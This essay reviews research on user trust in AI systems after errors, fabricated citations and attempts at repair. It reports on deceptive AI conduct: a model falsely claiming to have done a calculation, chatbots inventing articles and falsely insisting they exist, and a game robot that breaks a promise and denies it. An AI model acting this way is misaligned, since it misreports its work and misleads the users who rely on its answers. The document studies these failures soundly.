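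The model predicted more accurately than the participants in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. In the first study, confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human's less accurate predictions did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

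Some of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In one study, a model ranked the 50 US states by number of airline passengers. People with no experience of the model expected it to get 30 states exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen it work still expected about 15. But people had also overestimated human forecasters, and they held that against the humans less than against the model.

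These results support a narrower claim than the popular version. Participants were choosing between a machine and a person, not between a machine and no help, and many stayed with the machine after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that seeing errors can't be the only cause of the aversion, because some people avoided the model without having seen any.

The aversion also depends on how much control people have. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can always edit an answer or ignore part of it, so they are closer to the participants who could modify forecasts than to those who had to accept all ten of a model's predictions.

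Later experiments mostly don't show people abandoning AI assistants after errors. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. As participants saw it succeed and fail, they revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule would require. If they had overreacted to errors, we would expect them to revise faster than the rule requires. Slow revision also means that a few good answers won't restore much trust.

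The most direct comparison comes from the last experiment by Jones and colleagues. Participants discussed questions with an unnamed "advisor". The advisor was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and had been right in all or half of the first four conversations.

| Advisor's record | Persuaded the participant: AI | Persuaded the participant: human |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
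| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

Errors made a difference of 35 points for the AI and only 6 for the human, and the latter could be due to chance. This fits the original idea that people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from a person's. Yet an AI that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a human who had always been right. The AI lost a great deal of influence, but it had so much to begin with that nobody could call the result desertion. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the AI wrote messages about four times as long, and about half of the people talking to a human thought they were talking to an AI.)

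Some recent evidence points the other way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public as they used a decision-support system. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This is a real harm of distrust, but the result doesn't show that participants distrusted the system because they had seen it err.

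### From one topic to the whole assistant

In another version of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and had the AI make confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the subjects, but their bets still fell more than half as much on the one where the AI had not made confident errors. Participants also saw a label showing each question's type. Users may find it harder to keep subjects apart in real conversations, which have no such labels.

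Biswas and colleagues found a similar spread from one task to another. Each extra 10 points of believed accuracy at the end of one task predicted 3 to 4 extra points at the start of the next. They say rational users would start afresh with each task, because an AI that is good at grammar may be bad at planning a trip.

That seems too strict, because the same system does both jobs and its record in one is at least weak evidence about the other. How far a loss of trust should spread depends on whether the error reveals a gap in knowledge, which may be confined to one subject, or a lack of candor, which probably isn't. Neither experiment can separate the two, because both used simulated errors that gave participants no clue why the AI had gone wrong.

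People may also infer too much from an AI's answers because they assume the same tasks are hard for AI as for them. According to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans and its successes on hard ones. A friend who can't name Italy's capital probably knows little geography, but an assistant that gets the same question wrong may still be excellent at the subject. One silly mistake could therefore reduce people's trust in an assistant more than it should.

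### From one assistant to AI in general

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) used 13 studies with 3,724 participants to test whether one AI system's failure damages people's view of others. The failures concerned government services, such as deciding who receives benefits. People generalized from an AI's failure to other AI systems more than they generalized from a person's failure to other people. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much alike.

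Biswas and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Richardson and others. After people had used several algorithms for different predictions, the poor performance of one made them less willing to use unrelated ones.

Some of this generalizing may be justified for today's chatbots, because they work in similar ways and all fabricate sometimes. But it weakens a company's reason to make its own assistant honest. When one company's assistant fabricates, users also lose some trust in competitors' assistants, perhaps even those that abstain instead of fabricating.

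*The AI Double Standard* (2024) extends the idea to moral conduct. Its experiments compared a chatbot with a human personal assistant. Seeing one AI behave harmfully lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general more than seeing one human do the same lowered their opinion of human assistants. These experiments dealt with wrongdoing, not factual error, so they apply to fabrications only if users see a made-up answer as worse than a mistake.

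## Whether users see a fabrication as a mistake or as dishonesty

People forgive a failure of skill more readily than a lie, since they think that competent people sometimes fail but honest people don't cheat. How much trust a user loses after catching a fabrication may therefore depend on whether she sees it as a mistake or a lie. Invented citations are hard to classify. In 2023, a lawyer discovered that most of the cases in a court brief he had prepared with ChatGPT did not exist. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, complained of bogus decisions with bogus quotes and bogus citations. Citing the wrong case is an ordinary mistake, but most people would call a clerk a fraud if he made up quotations from a judgment that no court had issued.

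### Why it might be only an error

The usual definitions of lying exclude most fabrications. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, counts a statement as a lie if the assistant believes it is false when making it. A false statement is a factual error if the assistant believes it. Philosophers usually add that a liar must intend the listener to believe the statement.

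When DeepSeek wrongly placed Adam Kalai's dissertation at Harvard in 2005, it probably met neither condition. Nothing suggests that it had the right answer and withheld it. But a fabrication isn't a typical factual error either, because there may be no belief behind it, as when a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts.

Researchers also disagree about whether models have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior. Beliefs are often harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The paper also points out that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone, which would make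 its false statements mistakes rather than dishonesty.

### Why it might be dishonest all the same

People can be dishonest without lying about the facts. Suppose a student needs a reference for a claim in her essay and makes up a plausible author, title and year. She may believe the claim, but her tutor would still call this dishonest, because citing a source implies that she consulted it. An invented citation misleads readers about where the information came from, even if the information is correct. Readers are also likely to take its details as evidence that somebody checked.

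Mayer and colleagues define integrity as keeping to acceptable principles. Nearly everyone accepts the principle that you shouldn't present a guess as knowledge, so an assistant that regularly does this lacks integrity by their definition, whether or not it intends to deceive.

Seeing a fabrication as a mistake is probably more useful to a user deciding whether to believe the next answer. The earlier calculation about careful and bluffing assistants depended only on how often each kind makes things up, not on what it intended. But intent does help predict where the falsehoods will be. A liar tells falsehoods that serve a purpose, so someone who has caught her once should worry most about subjects on which she has something to gain. A fabricating assistant makes things up where its knowledge runs out, which may well be on something as harmless as the title of a dissertation, so a user who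 thinks of it as a liar will be suspicious of the wrong subjects.

### The view that it is bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth. A student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading is bullshitting in this sense. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's false statements better than "lies" or "hallucinations".

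Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions, and they call what it produces soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it, not to tell the truth.

Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims, as when the student pretends to have read the book. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because it presents itself as a normal conversation partner, but they admit this depends on controversial views about what counts as an intention.

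They object to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that a normally truthful process has failed, when the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. They accept the odd consequence that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that this misapplies Frankfurt's concept to something that isn't an agent. Hicks and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that a rock doesn't care about the truth either and nobody calls it a bullshitter, but they point out that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like claims. This is a reasonable defense of calling the text bullshit, but it gives less support to a user's judgement that the assistant lacks integrity, which is a judgement about its character.

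Hicks and colleagues' claim about what ChatGPT aims at is also open to doubt. Training can reward right answers as well as imitation, and even imitating knowledgeable people partly requires getting the facts right. They respond that good bullshit often contains some truth. True, but a bullshitter would sound equally sure whether or not he knew the answer. If a model answers when it has the information and abstains when it doesn't, its users have little reason to call it indifferent to the truth. Fisher (2024) similarly argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models with appropriate guardrails need not bullshit. How prone a model is to bullshitting depends on its make-up, as it does with human speakers.

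### What happens inside a model that lacks the answer

The argument over bullshit therefore depends partly on whether anything inside a model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Anthropic looked for such a distinction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its older models.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model it studied declines to answer by default, because an internal pathway that is normally on leads it to reply that it has too little information. When a question is about something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known answer" pattern of activity, which represents known people and things, suppresses this pathway and the model answers. The model declined to say which sport an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" pattern, it said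 quite consistently that he plays chess.

The suppression can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers found that the "known answer" pattern was weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When they suppressed the pattern strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So at least some invented citations seem to begin when the model recognizes a name and wrongly treats the answer as known. People make a similar mistake when they recognize a name and assume they know more about the person than they do. This supports the view that fabrication is an error.

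Other behavior in the same model is harder to excuse. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, though the researchers found no evidence of any calculation. Anthropic calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. But when the model found the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, so it doesn't bullshit on every problem.

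Even when a model describes its own work falsely, it may not have access to the correct description. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

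Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how often models answer despite internal signs that they shouldn't. They gave ten fairly small models both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

Before a model writes anything, it gives each possible opening word a score. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive result predicts that the model will answer. This rule matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

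The models' scores partly distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the answerable question's score leaned further toward answering 81% of the time on average. But the models were still set to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of each model. The components that promote answering are mostly active early in the computation, while those that promote abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the answering components almost eliminated needless abstentions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were strengthened a thousandfold. The researchers therefore consider hallucination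 a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

That may be too strong. A signal that ranks 81% of pairs correctly still makes many errors, so in some of these cases the model may not have detected that the question was unanswerable. A small program that the researchers trained to read the same components provides better evidence. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own scores, so the models contained useful information that they didn't use. But the program had learned from examples labelled answerable or unanswerable, and information that can be extracted with the help of such labels isn't necessarily something the model knows in the way that a person knows she is guessing.

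The models also leaned toward abstaining on 32% of the questions that did have an answer. Neither a liar nor a student trying to sound well read would have an obvious reason to do this. It looks more like a mechanism that often errs both in answering and in abstaining.

Anthropic describes Claude as inclined to decline until it recognizes something, while Nguyen and colleagues describe models that build up a tendency to answer and correct it late. Both could be right, since they studied different models and different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, a category that includes most invented citations and dates.

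Neither study provides evidence of an intention to deceive. That would require something like a model representing what the user will believe and choosing its answer to mislead her. At most, these results show that a model can answer despite internal signs that it shouldn't, which in a person would be careless or perhaps reckless. A quiz contestant who blurts out an answer just before she notices her doubts hasn't deceived anyone, but customers could reasonably think less of a pharmacist's character if he did the same every week.

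### Robots that fail and robots that cheat

Users can't see inside a model, so they have to judge a failure by how it looks. Robotics researchers have tested whether people punish a machine more for a moral failure than for a performance failure.

Zahra Rezaei Khavas and others designed a game in 2021 to study which kind of violation hurts trust more. A participant and a robot search for hidden objects over ten rounds, and each object affects the team's score, the collector's own score, or both (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022, *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*).

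| Object | Team's score | Collector's own score | What it suggests about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 | It is doing its job |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 | It is incompetent |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 | It is selfish |

A robot that collects red circles hurts the team as much as one that collects pink triangles, so any difference in trust should come from what people infer about the robot.

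In each round, participants decided whether to include the robot's points before seeing what it had collected. This decision is close to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, because participants had something to lose and couldn't monitor the robot. After the last round, they filled in a questionnaire about several aspects of trust.

About 100 people played the game online. Trivedi and colleagues report a preliminary result, without giving figures, that the moral violation significantly affected trust. This doesn't establish that it damaged trust more than the performance violation did.

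Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more directly in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*. Participants worked online with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust, either morally or through poor performance, and responded each time in one of five ways, such as apologizing or staying silent. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did.

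Selfish robots are an imperfect model of fabricating assistants, because an assistant doesn't earn points for itself by inventing a citation. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem. Participants went on a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard without warning, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

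Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity several times during the mission. The explanation that the partner had made an error repaired all three ratings, while the explanation that it had made a choice repaired only ability, perhaps because it implied that the partner's skills were fine. This held for both human and robot partners.

An assistant caught fabricating a citation could give the same two explanations. It could say that it confused one paper with another, or that it had no source and made up a plausible one because the user had asked for it. If people react as they did on the mission, the second explanation would leave them with lasting doubts about the assistant's integrity, even though the citation is equally false in both cases.

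Other evidence suggests that people care less about a machine's morals. In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, violations of ability affected people's negative feelings more than violations of integrity did. Positive feelings fell more when a robot failed at a task than when a human did, but after violations of integrity or benevolence, they fell more when a human was responsible. Kox and colleagues also cite experiments by Hidalgo and others in which people judged humans mostly by their intentions and machines mostly by outcomes.

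These results conflict less than they seem to, because feeling upset is different from losing trust. Someone may be angrier with a robot that drops things but warier of one that cheats. But if people judge machines mainly by outcomes, users may care less about whether an assistant was bluffing than about how much its false answer harmed them.

### How much intent people see in a machine

People seem to more readily believe that a machine has misunderstood something than that a person has. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 participants read replies that clashed with what had come before, and classified each as irony, misunderstanding or politeness. Half believed that a person had written the replies, and half that an AI had.

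| Participants' explanation | Reply attributed to a human | Reply attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 75% | 56% |
| Misunderstanding | 16% | 40% |
| Politeness | 9% | 4% |

(The percentages are shares of all the replies that participants classified. The difference for politeness could be due to chance.)

Participants were much more willing to treat odd replies as mistakes when they came from an AI than when they came from a person, but they still read more than half of the AI's odd replies as irony, which a speaker has to intend. So people do attribute intentions to an AI, though less often than to a person. Irony is harmless and the speaker wants the listener to notice it, so this doesn't show how often users would suspect an AI of deceiving them.

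Researchers who compared expressive humanoid robots with expressionless ones suggest that expressive cues make people see a mistake as a social violation instead of a technical malfunction (IMPO, *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*). The main experiment had only 50 participants, all men (Criminal Law Library Blog, *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*). A chatbot has no face, but it writes in the first person and often sounds friendly. If the explanation is right and extends to text, a chatty assistant's fabrications will look more like lies than those of a plain search tool.

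None of these experiments tests whether users see a chatbot's fabrication as a mistake or as dishonesty. A better test would show everyone the same invented citation, then tell some people that the assistant had confused two papers and others that it had made one up to avoid admitting ignorance. Peter Kim and others used a similar design in 2004 with an accountant's incorrect tax return. Researchers would then ask participants whether the assistant had lied and measure how far they relied on its next answer.

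### Whether the model or the company is to blame

A user who thinks a model can't be dishonest may still think its maker can be. Kox and colleagues argue that artificial agents have no intentions of their own, so their decisions ultimately reflect their developers' values. They give the example of security robots that patrol parking lots and intrude on people's privacy. People may come to mistrust both the robots and those who developed and deployed them, because the problem is the robots' purpose rather than their performance.

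A company can have intentions. It decides how confident its assistant should sound, and it can release the assistant knowing that it makes things up. A user could reasonably conclude that the assistant made a mistake but the company was dishonest, especially if the company had advertised the assistant as reliable. Hicks and colleagues repeat a worry that the word "hallucination" helps companies blame the model for faulty answers instead of taking responsibility.

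Whom users blame for a fabrication probably affects what they do next. Users who blame the model may try the company's next one, hoping it knows more. They have less reason to if they blame the company, because a more capable model from a company they consider dishonest could only be better at sounding right.

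## What apologies, denials and explanations repair

When a user catches an assistant in a fabrication, the assistant can apologize, deny the error or explain how it happened. Researchers call such attempts trust repair. An influential finding from research on people is that the best reply depends on whether the offence looks like a failure of competence or of integrity. Users might see a fabrication either way, so this finding alone doesn't settle how an assistant should reply. A less famous but more helpful finding from the same research is that a denial that later proves false does great damage, even if the original offence was an honest mistake.

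### The accountant and the false tax return

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with her last employer's accusation that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In some versions, the accusation was that she hadn't known the tax code well enough, and in others that she had done it on purpose. The recruiter had no proof.

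The applicant then either admitted responsibility, apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The researchers expected an apology to work better for ignorance and a denial to work better for deliberate wrongdoing, because people readily excuse one failure of skill but take one dishonest act as proof of bad character.

These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

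| Accusation and reply | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to take a risk on her | Likelihood of hiring her | Responsibility they would give her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 3.30 | 4.56 | 3.04 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 3.28 | 4.22 | 3.04 |
| Deliberate, apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.08 |
| Deliberate, denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 3.65 | 4.45 | 3.55 |

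The expected pattern appeared in perceived integrity, hiring and job responsibilities, but not in perceived competence or students' willingness to take a risk on her. The last measure, which included whether they would give her a critical task they couldn't monitor, is the closest to Mayer's definition of trust.

The support is also stronger for denial than for apology. Denying a deliberate offence clearly helped the applicant on all three measures that showed the pattern. Apologizing for ignorance helped her much less with hiring and made no difference to the responsibilities students would give her. It mostly made her look more honest.

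The apology may even have restored her reputation for honesty completely, though not her reputation for competence. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the applicant's integrity at 5.32 before they heard the accusation of ignorance and at 3.51 just after it. Students in the main experiment, who heard her admit to a lack of skill and apologize, rated it at 5.32. They rated her competence at 4.56, compared with 5.64 in the pilot before the accusation. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different groups of people.

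### When the truth comes out

In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had investigated the applicant and found them either guilty or innocent.

| Accusation | Board's ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
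| Deliberate | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

An applicant who had made a mistake out of ignorance, denied it and been found out (2.62 in the top row) seemed as dishonest as one who had admitted to falsifying a return. Students were also about as unlikely to hire her as they were to hire someone who had falsified a return and lied about it.

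The wording of the ruling may explain part of this. In both guilty versions, the board reported evidence of "malfeasance", which usually means wrongdoing and may have made an honest mistake look deliberate. But students who read the same ruling after an apology still rated the applicant's integrity at 4.60, so the denial clearly caused most of the damage.

Kim and colleagues were troubled that lying about a deliberate offence hardly lowered the applicant's perceived integrity, and they call it irrational to penalize false denials so little. A simpler explanation is that someone who has just been proved a cheat has little reputation for honesty left to lose. The lie did, however, reduce the likelihood of hiring her from 4.07 to 2.82.

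A true denial worked much better than an apology. An applicant whom the board cleared of deliberate wrongdoing scored 5.30 for integrity if she had denied it and 3.39 if she had apologized for it.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

People accused of something often neither apologize nor deny it. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) showed the interview to 102 graduate business students and added a version in which the applicant wouldn't say whether the accusation was true. She said the details should stay between her and her former employer.

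When the accusation was ignorance, students rated her integrity at 4.17 after this reply, about the same as after a denial (4.21) and well below her rating after an apology (4.98). When the accusation was deliberate wrongdoing, she scored 3.57, lower than after a denial (4.41) but higher than after an apology (2.22).

The researchers then tested a different scenario on 241 students in Singapore. A chief executive had persuaded his employees to accept a pay cut by promising to give up some stock himself, and a newspaper reported that he had received the stock anyway. Some students read that he hadn't understood the terms, and others that he had known all along. When the accusation was ignorance, students rated his integrity at 3.60 if he refused to comment, 3.99 if he denied it and 4.70 if he apologized. When the accusation was dishonesty, the ratings were low for all three responses, between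 2.27 and 2.81.

Ferrin and colleagues conclude that declining to comment is usually about as bad as apologizing or denying, whichever works worse. They suggest that people believe an accusation as soon as they understand it, and stop believing it only if they get a reason to. A refusal to comment offers no evidence of innocence and no sign that the person will do better. Many of the students in Singapore thought the refusal was fairly legitimate, but it didn't make them trust the executive.

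An assistant without web access may be unable to confirm whether an article it cited exists. "I can't verify that" would then be accurate, but it could easily sound evasive. The assistant would probably do better to add that it should have warned the user when it cited the article.

### Three replies about an invented article

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, wrote a scenario in which a woman called Alice asks a chatbot for a reference on mindfulness and productivity. It gives her a 2020 article by Smith and Brown in the *Journal of Mental Health and Productivity*. She looks it up and tells the chatbot that the article doesn't seem to exist.

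Suppose the chatbot insists that the article is real and that Alice's library must not have it. A denial helped the guilty accountant only as long as nobody could prove her guilt, and Alice can check another catalogue within a minute. Before the denial, she might have put the false reference down to a mix-up. Now the chatbot has made a false claim about the article twice, and if she reacts as the students did, she will think about as badly of its honesty as if it had deceived her on purpose.

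Most fabricated names, dates, titles and quotations are easy to check once somebody doubts them, so a false denial will rarely repair trust. It can work for claims that are hard to check, such as what a long book argues or why a treatment failed. Unfortunately, these are also the claims for which users most depend on the assistant to admit that it was wrong.

If the article exists and Alice has mistyped the title, the chatbot is right to insist that the article is real. Ashktorab and colleagues observe that current chatbots tend to take the blame for anything a user dislikes, without pushing back. If a chatbot apologizes for a real article, Alice loses a good source, so the chatbot should search for the article, if it can, before apologizing or insisting.

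If the chatbot then admits that the article doesn't exist and apologizes for offering it, the effect depends on how Alice sees the fabrication. If she sees it as a mistake, the apology should preserve much of the chatbot's reputation for honesty. If she sees it as dishonest, the apology confirms her suspicion. The rule about denying integrity violations would seem to favor a denial in that case, but she has already looked for the article. After proof of a deliberate offence, students thought the accountant equally dishonest whether she had denied it or apologized, and they were much less willing to hire her if she had denied it. So when the user can check, apologizing works about as well as denying, or better, however she interprets the fabrication.

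The chatbot could also explain that it wrote a reference typical of the subject without checking that it existed. This would help Alice see that the chatbot's other references may have the same problem.

But the explanation that restores the most trust may not be the true one. The partner on the simulated military mission regained more trust by blaming an error than by admitting to a choice, so a chatbot would probably look better to Alice if it said it had made a mix-up. That explanation may also be fabricated, since a chatbot's account of how it came to invent an article may be as unreliable as Claude's description of its own arithmetic.

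Evidence is mixed on whether blaming something else helps a machine keep or regain trust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that strayed from its instructions repaired the most trust by blaming outside causes and the least by admitting a failure of integrity. Ashktorab and colleagues cite another experiment in which a robot that blamed a fault in its own speech module kept more trust than one that shifted the blame.

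### Which apology people prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues had 162 people read Alice's conversation and two others. In one, the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong, and in the other, it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who wanted to be an engineer. For each conversation, participants saw apologies two at a time and chose the one they preferred. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry." An explanatory apology added a cause. For the invented article, the cause was that the chatbot answers from patterns in its training data without checking in real time. An empathic apology focused on the harm, such as wasted time and doubts about academic honesty.

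Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and empathic ones to rote ones. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, sounded like an excuse. For the invented article, the ranking matched the overall one, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

The researchers suggest that people have no settled idea of how a chatbot should apologize for something as strange as inventing an article. A person caught doing so is more likely to deny it than to apologize cheerfully and offer another. It is also possible that the wording hardly mattered, because whichever apology Alice received, the chatbot then gave her a real article on the subject, which was what she had wanted.

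Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it invented an article than after it gave the wrong reservation time, even though both are false statements of fact. One participant contrasted mixing up a time zone with "making an entirely fictional article up". This is some evidence that users see fabrications as different in kind from ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show that they consider them dishonest.

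Preferring one apology to another also doesn't show that someone trusts the chatbot. A person may prefer an explanation because it is interesting and still decide never to use the chatbot's references again. Every version included an apology, so the experiment can't show whether apologizing is better than just supplying the right reference. Some participants found the longer apologies tiresome. When people rejected an explanatory apology, 19% said it contained unnecessary information, 12% said it made excuses or shifted blame, and 7% said the explanation made the chatbot less credible.

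### When the machine denies it

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) is the most direct test of a machine's denial. In the study, 82 people played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against a small humanoid robot, with both players shooting at asteroids for points. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it.

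After breaking its promise, the robot exclaimed to some participants that it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like incompetence, while other participants saw it celebrate. After the round, it either apologized or denied what it had done, saying, "I didn't push the button to immobilize you."

In the next round, participants got their own power-up, which could either freeze the robot or blast all the asteroids on the screen. Blasting earned them about 90 points on average and freezing earned 58, so freezing the robot was mostly a way to get even. Participants were significantly more likely to freeze the robot if it had celebrated, and also if it had denied what it did.

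Participants had watched their own spaceship stop, and some had heard the robot admit to pressing the wrong button, so they could hardly believe its denial. The accountant's first denial had worked because it left people in doubt. A chatbot is in a position like the robot's when Alice has already looked up the article it invented.

Apologies from software seem to help. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, had 357 people use a simulated customer service chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. An apology raised trust compared with no repair, as did showing what had influenced the chatbot's interpretation and offering alternatives to choose from. Asking the user where the mistake lay did not raise trust. Repairs the chatbot made by itself worked better than those that needed the user's help.

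The human-like repairs (apologizing and asking) and the system-like ones (explaining and offering options) showed no significant difference overall. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes a later experiment by the same two researchers with 261 participants. Both approaches again restored trust about equally well, but people were more likely to keep using the chatbot after a system-like explanation.

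These were failures to understand what a shopper wanted, and the shopper could see immediately that something had gone wrong. Inventing an article is more serious and harder to notice, so an apology for it may repair less trust.

### Apologizing for the third time

An assistant that apologizes for inventing a reference may well invent another. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) distinguishes apologies, denials and explanations from promises, which state an intention to do better. Chatbots often combine several of these in one reply.

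*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) summarizes experiments on how well apologies, denials, explanations and promises repair trust when a robot keeps failing. Participants worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that was supposed to pick out boxes with the right serial numbers. The team lost time and points for each wrong box. After three mistakes, none of the strategies had fully restored participants' belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst.

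In a related experiment that measured trust after each mistake, the robot's reply made a significant difference only after the second mistake. Esterwood also reports that people saw a human-like robot as having less integrity than a machine-like one when it apologized, denied or promised. If that also applies to text, a chatbot that apologizes effusively may gain less trust than one that plainly states what was wrong.

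Promises are the riskiest of the four for a machine that will probably fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that broke such a promise lost more trust than if it had never responded to its failure. An assistant that promises Alice only real articles from now on has usually done nothing to make that true. If she discovers that its next reference is also invented, she will know that it has broken a promise as well as fabricated again.

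An explanation may need time to work. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. The robot told half of them only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone out of the building first. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust immediately fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.9 among those who got the explanation but only to 6.2 among the rest, although the robot had otherwise behaved identically with both groups. The sample is small, and the robot had a good excuse, which a fabricating assistant doesn't have. Still, many studies measure trust only once, right after the repair, and would have missed this benefit.

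### Trust without better answers

Some people will object to treating trust as something to restore, because a user who has just caught an assistant fabricating ought to trust it less. Language models can easily write graceful apologies. If an apology restores trust but the assistant fabricates as often as before, the user ends up worse off than if it had not apologized. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) uses the term "over-trust" for too much trust in an unreliable system, and a fluent apology could easily produce it.

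The objection is largely right. An apology between people is supposed to work because it signals that the person intends not to repeat the offence. An accountant embarrassed by a mistake about the tax code, for example, has every reason to study it. A chatbot's apology does not, by itself, change the model that invented the article. The correction may help for the rest of that conversation, but the next user who asks about mindfulness could be given the same invented Smith and Brown article.

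An apology is also poor evidence of whether an assistant is careful or bluffing. Suppose that, when caught, a careful assistant apologizes 99% of the time and a bluffing one 95% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.04. In the earlier example, one exposed fabrication lowered the user's confidence that she had a careful assistant from 50% to 10%. Hearing it apologize should leave her at about 10%, and if her confidence rises much above that, she is responding to the assistant's politeness.

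Assistants still have reason to apologize. An apology takes a second to read and acknowledges that the user was right, which matters if she was beginning to doubt herself. But a company should judge its assistant's apologies by whether users afterwards rely on the assistant when it is right and check it when it is likely to be wrong, rather than by how much trust the apologies restore.

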